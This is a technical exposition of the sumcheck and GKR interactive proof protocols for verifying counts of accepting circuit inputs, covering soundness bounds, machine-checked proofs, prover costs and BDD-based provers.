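The bound is not the probability that an accepted count is wrong, which also depends on how often provers make false claims. If a prover always lies, every count the verifier accepts from it is false, however rarely the verifier accepts one. The bound also applies only to a single attempt. If a prover can start again after each rejection, 10^15 attempts raise the bound from 3.5 in 10^16 to about 35%.

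Repeating the protocol with fresh challenges multiplies the errors, so requiring two successful runs lowers the bound in the example to about 1.2 in 10^31. A larger field lowers it further for the same amount of communication. With the prime 2^127 − 1, each element takes 16 bytes instead of eight, and the error of a single run is below 5 in 10^36. The bound is lower because two runs square both nd and p, whereas doubling the length of p squares only p.

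Some systems calculate with small primes and take only the challenges from a larger field. Kim analyses one that uses the 31-bit prime p = 2^31 − 2^24 + 1. Alone, this prime would give an error bound of about 4 in 10 million for n = 40 and d = 20. Drawing the challenges from an extension field with p^4 elements lowers the bound to about 4 in 10^35. This field is built from the integers modulo p much as the complex numbers are built from the real numbers. However, adding 1 to itself p times still gives 0 in the extension field, so the verifier would learn a 40-bit count only modulo p.

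### Two ways to break the protocol

If the verifier doesn't check the degree, a prover can almost always get a false count accepted. Suppose the prover claims a count of 5 for majority, working modulo 101. It can send 2X + 2 − X^100, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5. By Fermat's little theorem, X^100 = 1 modulo 101 for every nonzero X, so the polynomial equals the honest message 2X + 1 at every nonzero challenge. With probability 100/101, the prover therefore has a true claim to prove in the next round. If the challenge is 0, the prover tries the same trick again in the next round. It fails only if all three challenges are 0, a chance of about one in a million.

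The protocol also fails if the prover can predict a challenge. A prover that knows the first challenge will be 10 can falsely claim a count of 5 and send 87X + 60. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 are 60 and 147, which sum to 5 modulo 101. At X = 10 its value is 930, which is 21 modulo 101, the same value an honest message would have given. The prover can then send honest messages in every later round, and the verifier will accept the false count.

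The verifier must therefore draw each challenge only after it has received the polynomial. It does not need to keep the challenge secret afterwards, whereas the protocol for proving that two graphs are not isomorphic depends on a hidden coin toss. The verifier sends only random field elements, and complexity theorists call such a protocol public-coin. This property makes it possible to replace the challenges with hashes.

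When p = 2^61 − 1, the verifier can easily produce each challenge by reading 61 random bits as a number and drawing again in the rare case that all of them are 1.

### The original protocol for the permanent

The protocol that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found in December 1989 verifies the permanent of a matrix. Take three boys and three girls, where the first boy gets on with girls 1 and 2, the second with all three, and the third with girls 2 and 3. The matrix has a 1 for each compatible pair:

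| | Girl 1 | Girl 2 | Girl 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boy 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boy 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Its permanent is 3, the number of ways to pair everyone off. The verifier can split this number according to the first boy's partner. If he is paired with girl 1, the remaining boys and girls give the matrix C with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which has permanent 2. If he is paired with girl 2, they give the matrix D with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which has permanent 1. The prover states both permanents, and the verifier checks that they add up to 3.

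The verifier now has two claims to check instead of one. For an N × N matrix it would have N claims, and following up all of them would lead to N! claims. Lund and colleagues solved this by merging two claims into one. They use the line C + x(D − C), which passes through matrix C at x = 0 and matrix D at x = 1. In the example, the matrix at x has rows (1, 1) and (1 − x, 1), so its permanent is 2 − x. In general, the permanent of r × r matrices along such a line is a polynomial in x of degree at most r.

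The prover sends this polynomial. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 match the two claims, then picks a random x. Modulo 11, x = 5 gives the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (7, 1), and the polynomial gives a claimed permanent of −3, which equals 8. The verifier now has only one claim to check, about one 2 × 2 matrix. If either of the original claims was false, the new one is false with probability at least 1 − r/p.

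If the prover had claimed 4 pairings, for example, it could have stated a permanent of 2 for both C and D and sent the constant polynomial 2. These answers would have passed the checks, but at x = 5 the prover would have had to prove that a matrix with permanent 8 has permanent 2.

The verifier keeps splitting and merging until it has a 1 × 1 matrix, whose permanent is its only entry. This takes N − 1 splits and N(N − 1)/2 merges, and the total error is below N³/p. The prime p lies between N! and 2·N! because the permanent can be as large as N!. For N = 20, the error is below 3.3 in 10^15.

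László Babai suggested merging all the claims at once, using a curve through all the smaller matrices instead of a line through two of them. This reduces the number of rounds from about N² to about N. Beame and Lowd present the protocol in this form, with the smaller matrices at x = 1, …, n, and stress that the random x must be able to take other values. If x were always one of 1, …, n, the verifier would check only one of the smaller matrices, like the verifier that tosses a coin to choose half of a sum.

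Each round of sumcheck uses the same two steps. It splits a sum into the parts with x_i = 0 and x_i = 1, then merges them using one polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are the two parts. Merging is easier than for the permanent because the two parts already lie on a line along which only x_i changes.

In the permanent protocol, the prover only has to answer questions about permanents. Lund and colleagues used this to test software. A tester can play the verifier and let a program that is supposed to compute permanents supply the prover's answers. With high confidence, the tester learns either that the program's answer for a particular matrix is right or that the program makes a mistake on some matrix.

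### Machine-checked proofs of soundness

The soundness proof is short, but errors in this field are common enough that several groups have checked it by computer. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) lists flaws in published proof systems. One paper understated the probability of successful cheating. A system used by the cryptocurrency Zcash was insecure because its public setup data contained extra information.

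Sumcheck's completeness and soundness have been proved in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small program, the kernel, checks every logical step. The main proof relies only on a list of assumptions about polynomials, the most important of which limits the number of points where two different one-variable polynomials can agree. A separate part proves that ordinary polynomials satisfy these assumptions. This separation should make it easier to reuse the proof for versions of sumcheck over other algebraic structures.

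Formalizing the proof exposed a gap in the usual textbook argument, which uses induction on the number of variables and assumes that each round removes exactly one. A round can remove more than one. For example, substituting x = 0 into xy gives 0, which contains neither variable. The formal proof therefore works through a fixed list of variables, whether or not they still occur in the polynomial.

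The machine-checked bound is weaker than nd/p as defined here, because it uses the total degree of f, the largest sum of exponents in any term. For majority, the total degree is 3 instead of 1, so the bound is 9/101 instead of 3/101. In the 40-variable example, the total degree can reach 800, and the bound becomes about 1.4 in 10^14. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues point out that the largest degree in a single variable would also work and give a tighter bound. Kim proves this tighter bound, but the proof is not machine-checked.

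Anyone who relies on a formal proof still has to read the definitions. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a blog post by the company Succinct about its own project, warns that a proof assistant can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended, and that a full cryptographic protocol may require auditing a thousand lines of definitions. Sumcheck is much easier to audit. In the Isabelle file *Theory Sumcheck_Protocol*, one line defines the set of true claims, and a short recursive function defines the protocol.

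The theorem also assumes perfect randomness. The formal model takes the challenges as a given list of uniformly random field elements, and the proof does not cover the device that generates them. The project also did not produce a verified program, although Garvía Bosshard and colleagues expected extracting one from the formalization to take little extra effort.

Kim built on the Isabelle proof to analyse the GKR protocol, which runs one sumcheck for each layer of a circuit. The development has about 11,000 lines. AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote its proofs under Kim's direction. This doesn't weaken the proofs, because Isabelle's kernel checks them the same way whoever wrote them.

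The main gap is that the machine-checked theorem doesn't bound the probability that the actual verifier accepts a false claim. For each layer, the machine-checked bound applies to any polynomial of suitable degree that has the right values on 0/1 inputs, and the development uses the multilinear one. The actual verifier evaluates a polynomial of higher degree, which agrees with the multilinear one on 0/1 inputs but usually not at a random point, as with the two polynomials for majority. Kim closes this gap with a proof on paper.

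Kim also reports a vacuous theorem that Isabelle accepts. It derives a better bound from the assumption that every possible layer has a polynomial of total degree at most 4. Isabelle's kernel correctly confirms that the bound follows from this assumption, but the assumption is false because some layers have no such polynomial.

Kim's results don't cover the verifier program, which is written in Rust. A user would still have to trust the program's arithmetic library and the way it generates challenges, as well as the compiler and the operating system.

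Other projects use the proof assistant Lean. *sumcheck-lean4* contains a prover, a verifier, and machine-checked proofs of completeness and soundness. According to *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), the library ArkLib also formalizes sumcheck but leaves out implementation details. Kim says another library, complexitylib, has a machine-checked proof of completeness and soundness for GKR on layered circuits of addition and multiplication gates.

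## How much work must the prover do?

In the 40-variable example, the verifier does fewer than 1,600 multiplications. The prover does far more, because each of its messages is a sum over every 0/1 setting of the remaining variables.

### The direct method

In round i, the prover needs the polynomial g_i, which has degree at most d, so its values at d + 1 points determine it. Each value is a sum of 2^(n−i) terms, one for each 0/1 setting of the variables after x_i. Each term takes about S field operations, because the prover evaluates the circuit's polynomial gate by gate. Round i therefore costs about (d + 1)·S·2^(n−i) operations. Since 2^(n−1) + 2^(n−2) + … + 1 = 2^n − 1, all the rounds together cost about

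(d + 1)·S·2^n

field operations. Half of this work falls in the first round and 99.9% in the first ten.

The 40-variable formula has d = 20 and at most 799 gates, so its prover does about 21 × 799 × 2^40 = 1.8 × 10^16 operations. At a billion operations per second, that takes 213 days. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026) quotes a general bound of O(S²·2^n) for formulas of size S, which follows from the same sum because d is at most S.

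Counting by exhaustive search takes only S·2^n gate evaluations on single bits. A 64-bit processor can evaluate a gate on 64 inputs with one instruction, while a field operation handles one term and takes several instructions. With d = 20, the direct prover therefore executes more than 21 × 64 = 1,344 times as many instructions as a program that only counts.

### Folding a table

The direct method evaluates the whole circuit again for every term in every round. If the polynomial has degree 1 in each variable, the prover can avoid this by keeping a table of its values on all 2^n inputs. After a challenge r, it takes each pair of entries a and b that differ only in x_i, with a at x_i = 0 and b at x_i = 1, and replaces them with

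a + (b − a)·r

This is the polynomial's value at x_i = r, because the polynomial is linear in x_i. The table is now half as long and ready for the next round.

In the majority run modulo 101, the table starts with the circuit's eight outputs. The first challenge, 10, folds them into four entries, which are the values for (x2, x3) = 00, 01, 10 and 11:

| Challenges so far | Table | Sum |
|---|---|---|
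| 10 | 0, 10, 10, 1 | 21 |
| 10, 7 | 70, 48 | 17 |
| 10, 7, 5 | 61 | 61 |

The entries with x2 = 0 add up to 10 and those with x2 = 1 add up to 11, so the prover sends X + 10. The prover then uses the challenge 7 to combine the first entry with the third, giving 0 + (10 − 0)·7 = 70, and the second with the fourth, giving 10 + (1 − 10)·7 = −53, or 48 modulo 101. The sums are the claims the verifier computed in the original run.

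Folding takes one multiplication per pair, or 2^n − 1 in total, and about four times as many additions and subtractions. The number of gates matters only when the prover first fills the table, which it can do by running the circuit on ordinary bits.

The method extends to a product of d polynomials that each have degree 1 in every variable. The prover keeps a table for each factor, extends every pair of entries to d + 1 points, and multiplies the factors at each point. According to *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026), this takes about d²·2^n multiplications and d·2^n table entries.

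For most circuits, a single table of outputs is enough for the prover, but the verifier cannot evaluate the multilinear extension at a random point without help.

### One layer at a time

In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published the GKR protocol, in which the prover helps with this final evaluation too. They designed it for a cloud server that runs a polynomial-time computation for a weak client. The "muggles" in their paper's title are provers without Merlin's magical powers.

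To apply it to a count, we imagine 2^n copies of the circuit side by side, with copy x running on input x. The gates form layers, with the output gate at the top and the input bits at the bottom, and each gate takes its inputs from the layer directly below. If a wire would skip a layer, we add gates that copy its value, and these count towards S.

*Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) explains the GKR protocol by first describing two simpler ones that fail. If the verifier asks for both inputs of every gate it checks, the number of questions doubles with each layer. If it follows only one randomly chosen input, a prover that lies about a single gate near the bottom of a D-layer circuit is caught with probability only about 2^-D. GKR avoids both problems by having the verifier ask about the multilinear extension of each layer, where a single wrong gate changes the value at almost every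 point.

The protocol begins with a sumcheck over the outputs of the 2^n copies. The prover can use the table method. For majority, the run is the one above, which ends with the claim that the multilinear extension of the outputs equals 61 at (10, 7, 5). We can think of this point as the number of a "virtual copy" of the circuit, since the numbers of real copies contain only 0s and 1s.

It is tempting to ask for the values of the two wires that enter the last OR gate in this virtual copy and apply the rule for OR. The wires' extensions have the values 70 and 38 there, but 70 + 38 − 70·38 is 74 modulo 101, not 61. The gate rules hold only in real copies. The value in a virtual copy is a weighted sum over all the real ones, in which copy x has the weight

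eq(r, x) = the product of r_j·x_j + (1 − r_j)(1 − x_j) over all n bits

These are the factors that gave each input's probability when the bits were biased, with the challenges r in place of the biases.

The protocol then works down through the layers. Let V be the multilinear extension of one layer's values and U that of the layer below. Both depend on the copy's number and on the gate's label, which is also a string of bits. For a layer of AND gates,

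V(r, s) = the sum of eq(r, x)·W(s, a, b)·U(x, a)·U(x, b) over all 0/1 values of x, a and b

Here W is the multilinear extension of the wiring, which is 1 if gate s takes its inputs from gates a and b and 0 otherwise. OR and NOT gates have similar terms with their own rules. A claim about V at one point becomes a claim about U at one point in four steps:

1. The prover and verifier run sumcheck on this sum, which leaves random points r', a' and b' in place of x, a and b.
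2. The prover states the values U(r', a') and U(r', b').
3. The verifier computes eq(r, r') and W(s, a', b') itself, and checks that the four factors multiply to the last claim.
4. To merge the two claims about U, the prover sends U as a polynomial along the line through the two points. The verifier checks the polynomial at both points and picks a random third point on the line.

The last step is the same trick that merged two permanents into one. After the bottom layer, the verifier has a claim about the input bits, which it can check on its own. Jin calls this check the verifier's heaviest computation in the general protocol, because the verifier must process the entire input. For a count, the check is easy. Input bit j of copy x is x_j, so input bit j of the virtual copy r is r_j.

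Each layer starts with a new multilinear extension, so degrees do not multiply from layer to layer. No variable in the sumchecks has a degree above 3.

### What GKR costs

If the sumcheck for a layer of w gates goes through the bits of the copy number first, each message is a sum over pairs of copies and over the w gates. For each gate and each pair, the prover multiplies the gate's two inputs and its weight at three points, and derives the value at a fourth point from the current claim. This takes six multiplications, plus one to fold the table. The number of pairs halves each round, so the layer needs about 7·w·2^n multiplications. Once challenges have replaced all the bits of the copy number, one virtual copy remains, and the rounds for a and b add little work. The whole circuit needs about 7·S·2^n multiplications, with no factor for the degree of the circuit's polynomial.

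The verifier's work depends mainly on the number of layers. Suppose a circuit with 40 input bits has 50 layers of 200 gates. A gate's label takes 8 bits, so each layer needs 40 + 8 + 8 = 56 rounds, and the whole protocol has 2,840 rounds including the first sumcheck. With the prime 2^61 − 1, the prover sends about 87 kB, and the soundness error is at most about 3.5 in 10^15. Evaluating the wiring polynomials takes roughly 60,000 multiplications. The verifier has to read the circuit only once, regardless of the number of copies.

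If the same 10,000 gates form 1,000 layers of 10 gates, the protocol needs about 48,000 rounds and the prover sends about 1.5 MB, so GKR is a poor fit for deep, narrow circuits. But 48,000 rounds is still well below the 400,000 checks CPCertify might need for a circuit of this size, since it makes up to n checks per gate.

The original theorem, as Jin presents it, applies to circuits that a program with very little memory can generate, which lets the verifier evaluate the wiring polynomial without reading the whole circuit. The condition is unnecessary for 2^n identical copies of a circuit, because the wiring of one copy describes them all.

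### Faster provers

The first GKR provers ran in polynomial time but were too slow for practical use. In 2013, Justin Thaler reduced the prover's time to linear in circuit size for circuits with regular wiring, and to nearly linear for many copies of one arbitrary circuit. Libra, a proof system presented by Tiancheng Xie and colleagues in 2019, made the prover's time linear for any layered circuit. The estimate of 7·S·2^n relies on Libra's method for the rounds over gate labels.

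Later work has reduced the constant factors. Dao and colleagues tested their improvements in Jolt, a system that proves that a program ran correctly. Before these improvements, sumchecks took 65 to 70% of the Jolt prover's time for runs of about a billion processor cycles.

One improvement uses the small size of the initial table entries. In a 256-bit field, Dao and colleagues estimate that multiplying two arbitrary elements takes about 32 times as much computation as multiplying two machine words, while multiplying a machine word by an arbitrary element takes about 8 times as much. The prover does most of its work in the early rounds, when only a few large random numbers have entered the calculation, so it can replace many of the large multiplications with smaller ones. Counting is an ideal case because every table entry starts as a single bit.

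The prover can also save work when multiplying many factors. It splits the d factors into two groups, multiplies each group at only as many points as its lower degree requires, and extends the results to the rest of the d + 1 points mostly with additions. For d = 32, this takes 190 full multiplications per table entry, compared with 992 when all the factors are multiplied at every point.

In one of Jolt's main components, the combined improvements made the prover up to 10.9 times as fast as a version without them and cut peak memory by a factor of up to 17.5. When the unoptimized version ran short of memory, the improved prover was up to 57.9 times as fast. A sumcheck with many factors became 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast. The largest speedups came from a variant that slightly changes the first rounds of the protocol, but most of the techniques leave the verifier and the soundness error unchanged.

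Thaler (2025) argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that the fastest proof systems are fast because they exploit repeated structure in a computation. Exact counting is highly repetitive because it evaluates the same circuit on all 2^n inputs. But the number of evaluations doubles with each added input bit, so a 10.9-fold speedup allows only about three and a half more bits in the same time.

### Memory

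A table of 2^n field elements at eight bytes each takes 8.6 GB for n = 30 and 8.8 TB for n = 40. A GKR prover that stores complete tables needs one such table for every gate in the layer it is working on.

The table of outputs starts as bits, which take 137 GB for n = 40. After six challenges, the folded table has 2^34 entries and also takes 137 GB. Until then, the prover can keep the original bits and recompute each folded entry from the block of at most 64 bits it depends on. This avoids a peak of several terabytes, but the memory still doubles with each additional input bit.

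At the other extreme, the prover can store almost nothing and rerun the circuit on every input in every round. *A Time-Space Tradeoff for the Sumcheck Prover* (Chiesa, Fedele and colleagues, 2024) compares an earlier method of this kind, which uses logarithmic memory but more than linear time, with the folding method, which uses linear memory and linear time. For n = 40, the low-memory method needs 40 passes over the inputs.

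For a single multilinear polynomial, a good compromise is for the prover to go through all the inputs just twice. Suppose n = 40. In the first pass, the prover adds up the outputs separately for each setting of the first 20 bits. The resulting table has 2^20 entries, takes 8.4 MB, and is enough to compute the first 20 messages by folding. In the second pass, the prover multiplies each output by the weight that the first 20 challenges give to its input, and adds up the results separately for each setting of the last 20 bits. This second table, also 8.4 MB, gives the remaining 20 messages.

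*Time-Space Trade-Offs for Sumcheck* (Baweja, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) gives a general trade-off of this kind. For a table of N = 2^n values and any k, its prover uses O(N^(1/k)) memory and O(kN) time. Baweja and colleagues also prove that no non-adaptive prover, a class that includes every known sumcheck prover, can do better.

Products are harder, because the sum of a product is not the product of the sums. GKR needs products in every layer, since each gate multiplies its inputs. For a product of a fixed number of factors, Baweja and colleagues' prover uses the same amount of memory but takes O(N(log log N + k)) time. The extra term grows very slowly, and log₂ log₂ N is only about 5.3 for n = 40. In their tests, the prover used up to 120 times less memory than the folding method and took less than twice as long. They also give evidence that some slowdown is unavoidable. If a certain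 problem about multiplying polynomials is as hard as it seems, any prover of a natural kind that uses much less than √N memory needs the extra log log N factor.

For a prover that counts, then, memory is a much less serious obstacle than time.

### Time on a GPU

In *zkDuel*, Narang, Daftardar and Reagen (2026) timed complete sumchecks on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. They used 25 polynomial constraints from real proof systems and checked the results against a separate CPU calculation. With tables of 2^24 rows in a 256-bit field, the simplest family of constraints took 17 ms. The geometric mean over the 24 constraints compared at this size was 74 ms.

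These figures give a rough estimate of the GKR prover's time. For each row, the prover evaluates a small polynomial at a few points, which is similar to the work for one gate in one copy of the circuit. If the two take equally long, a circuit with S = 10,000 gates takes 10,000 × 2^(n−24) times as long as one benchmark run. For n = 30, this is 640,000 × 17.11 ms, or about 3 hours, for the simplest constraints. The memory columns use eight bytes per field element, and the last column is for a layer of 200 gates.

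| n | Gates in all copies | Time at 17 ms | Time at 74 ms | One table | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^10 | 11 seconds | 46 seconds | 8.4 MB | 1.7 GB |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 3 hours | 13 hours | 8.6 GB | 1.7 TB |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 130 days | 1.5 years | 8.8 TB | 1.8 PB |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 360 years | 1,600 years | 9.0 PB | 1.8 EB |

The times could be too high or too low by a sizeable factor. A 61-bit prime would make the arithmetic faster than in the benchmark, where multiplying two 256-bit numbers takes 64 smaller multiplications plus a reduction. But the benchmark kept its tables in the GPU's memory, and its largest successful run used 77.3 GB. A prover for n = 30 or more would have to recompute values or move data in and out of that memory, which would slow it down.

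Adding GPUs shortens the proving time, because they can handle different copies of the circuit and then add up their partial sums. With 1,000 GPUs working at full efficiency, n = 40 would take between 3 and 14 hours, and n = 50 between four months and a year and a half. Narang and colleagues compare their mean of 74 ms with 16 ms for zkPHIRE, a published accelerator design. A specialised chip with that speedup could handle only about two more input bits in the same time.

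Proving the count takes far more work than computing it. For n = 30, a processor core running 3 billion instructions per second, each evaluating one gate on 64 inputs, could count the accepting inputs in about a minute. The GPU takes hours to prove the same count.

### Can the prover avoid exponential time?

A prover has to state the count, so it can't be faster than the best counting algorithm.

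*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of Anthropic's and OpenAI's counting algorithms as 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)) for formulas in which each condition involves a bounded number of variables. The question remains open for formulas whose conditions can have any length. One surviving hypothesis is that no algorithm can decide in 2^(cn) steps, for any constant c below 1, whether such a formula has a solution, even allowing an extra factor polynomial in the number of conditions. These formulas are a special case of circuits, so a prover that handled every circuit within such a bound would refute the hypothesis.

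Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved the algorithm's analysis and calculated when it overtakes the best older methods, to find out how far it is from being useful. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover fell from about 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes this one can gain anything on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

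A proof that counting must be slow also seems far off. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that nobody has even shown that any function in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input length.

### How much power an honest prover needs

The prover in an interactive proof may be arbitrarily powerful, but an honest sumcheck prover only needs to be able to solve #P problems. Given an oracle that returns exact counts in one step, it could run in polynomial time.

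This takes an argument, because the prover's messages after the first challenge are sums of field elements, not counts of accepting inputs. In the majority run, for example, the table after the challenge 10 is 0, 10, 10, 1. But the sum of these entries, 21, is also the number of accepting inputs of a different circuit, which takes x2, x3 and a number t and accepts if t is less than the table entry for x2 and x3. It accepts no value of t for the first entry, ten each for the second and third, and one for the fourth.

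The same construction works for any polynomial f that a program can evaluate quickly. To find g_i(a), the prover builds a circuit whose inputs are the remaining bits and a number t between 0 and p − 1. The circuit evaluates f with the earlier challenges and a substituted for the first i variables, and accepts if t is less than the result. The oracle counts the accepting inputs, and this count modulo p is g_i(a). The prover needs d + 1 points in each of n rounds, so it queries the oracle n(d + 1) times, or 840 times in the 40-variable example.

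Goenka and Jhanwar use a similar reduction for formulas in which each condition has at most three variables. They state it for weighted counting, in which each assignment contributes a product of whole numbers instead of 0 or 1. With m conditions, the prover needs at most n + 3m weighted counts for all its messages. An ordinary counting program may not compute weighted counts, so a fast one does not always give a fast prover.

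Even when the claim is K = 0, a prover that can only decide satisfiability may be unable to answer the verifier. The formula x1 AND (NOT x1) AND x2 has no satisfying assignments, and its polynomial x1(1 − x1)x2 is 0 on every 0/1 input. The first message is X − X², which is 0 at X = 0 and X = 1. But if the first challenge is 5, the next claim is that the sum over x2, with x1 set to 5, equals −20, or 81 modulo 101. Knowing that the formula is unsatisfiable is enough to make the original claim, but from the second round on the prover has to compute nonzero sums.

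## Can a program that counts faster than brute force also prove its count?

Practical counting programs exploit structure, such as parts of a formula that share no variables, so they rarely go through all 2^n inputs and can count the solutions of some very large formulas. The sumcheck and GKR provers gain nothing from such structure, because each message is a sum over every setting of the remaining variables. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024), in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, estimate that a prover checking ten million assignments per second can handle at most 33 variables in 20 minutes.

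They also propose a standard for better provers. A protocol is competitive with an algorithm if the prover's running time exceeds the algorithm's by at most a factor polynomial in the input length. Formulas that are easy for the algorithm are therefore also fairly easy for the prover. The textbook prover does not meet this standard because it takes exponential time even on the easiest formulas.

After the first challenge, a prover needs weighted counts, which an ordinary counting program may not be able to compute. Goenka and Jhanwar found that the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis can compute them. For 3-SAT formulas whose number of clauses is at most proportional to n, this gives an honest prover that runs in time 2^O(n/√(log n)), up to a polynomial factor, with the same verifier and messages as before. But these algorithms beat exhaustive search only on formulas far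 too large to store. A practical prover needs a different method, and the best-developed one uses binary decision diagrams.

### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a flowchart for a Boolean function. Each node tests one variable, and every path tests the variables in the same order. The diagram contains no duplicate nodes, and it omits any test whose two outcomes lead to the same place. The BDD for the majority of three bits starts at node A:

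| Node | Tests | If 0 | If 1 | Polynomial | Value at (10, 7, 5) modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | B | C | x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 − 2x1x2x3 | 61 |
| B | x2 | output 0 | D | x2x3 | 35 |
| C | x2 | D | output 1 | x2 + x3 − x2x3 | 78 |
| D | x3 | output 0 | output 1 | x3 | 5 |

Counting takes one small calculation per node. The share of inputs that lead from a node to output 1 is the average of the shares for its two successors. This gives 1/2 for D, 1/4 for B, 3/4 for C and 1/2 for A, so K is half of the 8 inputs, or 4.

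The polynomials come from a similar rule. If a node tests x, and its successors for x = 0 and x = 1 have the polynomials u and v, the node has the polynomial

(1 − x)u + xv

This is linear in x, so the top node's polynomial is the multilinear extension of the function. A prover can evaluate it at any point of the field by going through the nodes once from the bottom up, as in the last column. Counting is the special case where every variable is set to 1/2, which makes the rule average u and v.

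A BDD can be much smaller than a table. For the majority of 101 bits, a table has 2^101 entries, but the BDD has only 2,601 nodes. Each node corresponds to a count of 0s and a count of 1s read so far. The result is still open only while both counts are between 0 and 50, which gives 51 × 51 = 2,601 pairs of counts.

The size of a BDD can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the variables. Take 20 pairs of bits and a function that outputs 1 if both bits of some pair are 1. Testing the pairs one after another takes 40 nodes, but testing the first bit of every pair before any of the second bits takes about two million. Randal Bryant, who developed BDDs in their modern form, proved in 1991 that some functions, such as the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers, need an exponentially large BDD in every order.

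To count a circuit's accepting inputs, a BDD solver builds a diagram for each gate, starting from the inputs, and computes the count K from the output gate's diagram. Sending that diagram to the verifier would not prove the count, because the verifier would still have to check that the diagram computes the same function as the circuit. The diagram could also be exponentially larger than the circuit.

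### One claim per gate

CPCertify, the protocol of Couillard and colleagues, solves this problem by working through the original circuit from the output to the inputs. At each gate, the verifier has one claim about the value of the gate's multilinear polynomial at some point. The first claim is that the output gate's polynomial equals K/2^n when every variable is 1/2.

The rule for an AND or OR gate gives a polynomial whose degree may be 2 in some variables, but the claim is about the version reduced to degree 1. The verifier therefore first undoes the degree reductions, one variable at a time, using the random-point check described earlier. It then asks the prover for the values of the gate's two inputs and applies the gate rule.

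For the last OR gate of the majority circuit, the claim modulo 101 is that the value at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is 1/2, which is 51. In each check, the average of the message's values at X = 0 and X = 1 must equal the current claim:

| Variable | Prover's message | Check | Challenge | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | 51X + 76 | (76 + 26)/2 = 51 | 5 | 28 |
| x2 | 51X + 53 | (53 + 3)/2 = 28 | 7 | 6 |
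| x1 | 8X² + 35X + 35 | (35 + 78)/2 = 6 | 10 | 74 |

The prover now states that the two wires entering the gate have the values 70 and 38 at (10, 7, 5). The verifier calculates 70 + 38 − 70·38, which is 74, as claimed. The same calculation failed in the GKR example because the claim there was 61, the value of the reduced polynomial. GKR handles this difference by summing over all copies of the circuit, whereas CPCertify undoes the reductions.

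The verifier now has one claim for each of the two wires and continues with the gates they come from. A NOT gate needs no message, since the verifier can subtract the claimed value from 1. For a claim about an input bit x_i, the verifier checks that the claimed value equals the ith coordinate of the point.

If a gate's output leads to several other gates, the verifier ends up with several claims about it, usually at different points, and merges them one variable at a time. Suppose the prover claims that the gate x1 AND x2 has value 70 at (10, 7) and 21 at (3, 7). For each claim, the prover sends the gate's polynomial with x2 = 7 and x1 left open, which is 7X both times. The verifier checks that 7X is 70 at X = 10 and 21 at X = 3, then picks one challenge for both. If the challenge is 4, both become the single claim that the gate has value 28 at (4, 7). If the prover had claimed 22 instead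 of 21, it would have needed a different polynomial for that claim to pass the check. The two polynomials would then probably have different values at the challenge, and the verifier would reject.

The chance of being fooled in a merging step doesn't grow with the number of claims, because it is enough to follow one false claim. Every polynomial has degree at most 2, so a random challenge makes that claim true with probability at most 2/p. If the circuit has s gates and inputs in total, the protocol has at most 2ns steps in which a false claim could become true, so the soundness error is at most 4ns/p. For 40 inputs, 10,000 gates and the prime 2^61 − 1, this bound is about 7 in 10^13.

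### The solver's intermediate steps are the prover's polynomials

The prover has to evaluate each gate's polynomial at every stage of degree reduction. The fully reduced polynomials are easy to evaluate because they are those of the BDDs the solver already builds. Couillard and colleagues found that the partly reduced ones also appear during the solver's work, as unfinished diagrams.

Suppose the solver has diagrams u and v for the inputs of an OR gate. It starts with the task "u OR v" and expands it at the first variable, x1, replacing the task with a node that tests x1 and leads to two smaller tasks, one for x1 = 0 and one for x1 = 1. At the last gate of the majority circuit, the new tasks are "0 OR (x2 AND x3)" and "x2 OR x3". The solver expands these at x2 and then at x3, until no tasks remain. It never does the same task twice, so the number of tasks is at most the number of nodes in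 u times the number in v.

Each task also has a polynomial, given by the gate rule. If a task has polynomial P, the node that replaces it has the polynomial (1 − x1)·P(0) + x1·P(1), which is the result of applying the linearization operator to P. Expanding all tasks at one variable therefore performs one degree reduction. In the majority example, expanding at x1 gives (1 − x1)x2x3 + x1(x2 + x3 − x2x3), which is already linear in all three variables. That is why only the last message in the table, sent when the verifier undid the reduction in x1, contained a square.

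Ordinary BDD software finishes one branch before starting the next, but the prover has to expand the tasks level by level. The protocol then needs the unfinished diagrams in reverse order. To save memory, the implementation stores only the finished diagram and the changes made at each level, then undoes those changes one at a time.

The main theorem compares the prover with a BDD solver that takes time T, where T is greater than ns. The prover builds all its diagrams in O(T) time. Evaluating them separately for every challenge would take O(nT), but consecutive challenges affect only two neighbouring levels of a diagram, so the implementation reuses the results for all other levels and takes O(T). The verifier takes O(n²s) time, which depends on the circuit but not on the size of the diagrams. These bounds count each field operation as one step.

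The prover's time is thus proportional to the solver's, whereas a GKR prover takes about 7·S·2^n multiplications whatever the circuit computes. But T includes the diagrams of all the gates, which can be much larger than the final one. If K = 0, for example, the final diagram is just the output 0, even though the diagrams for earlier gates may have been enormous.

### Tests on quantified formulas

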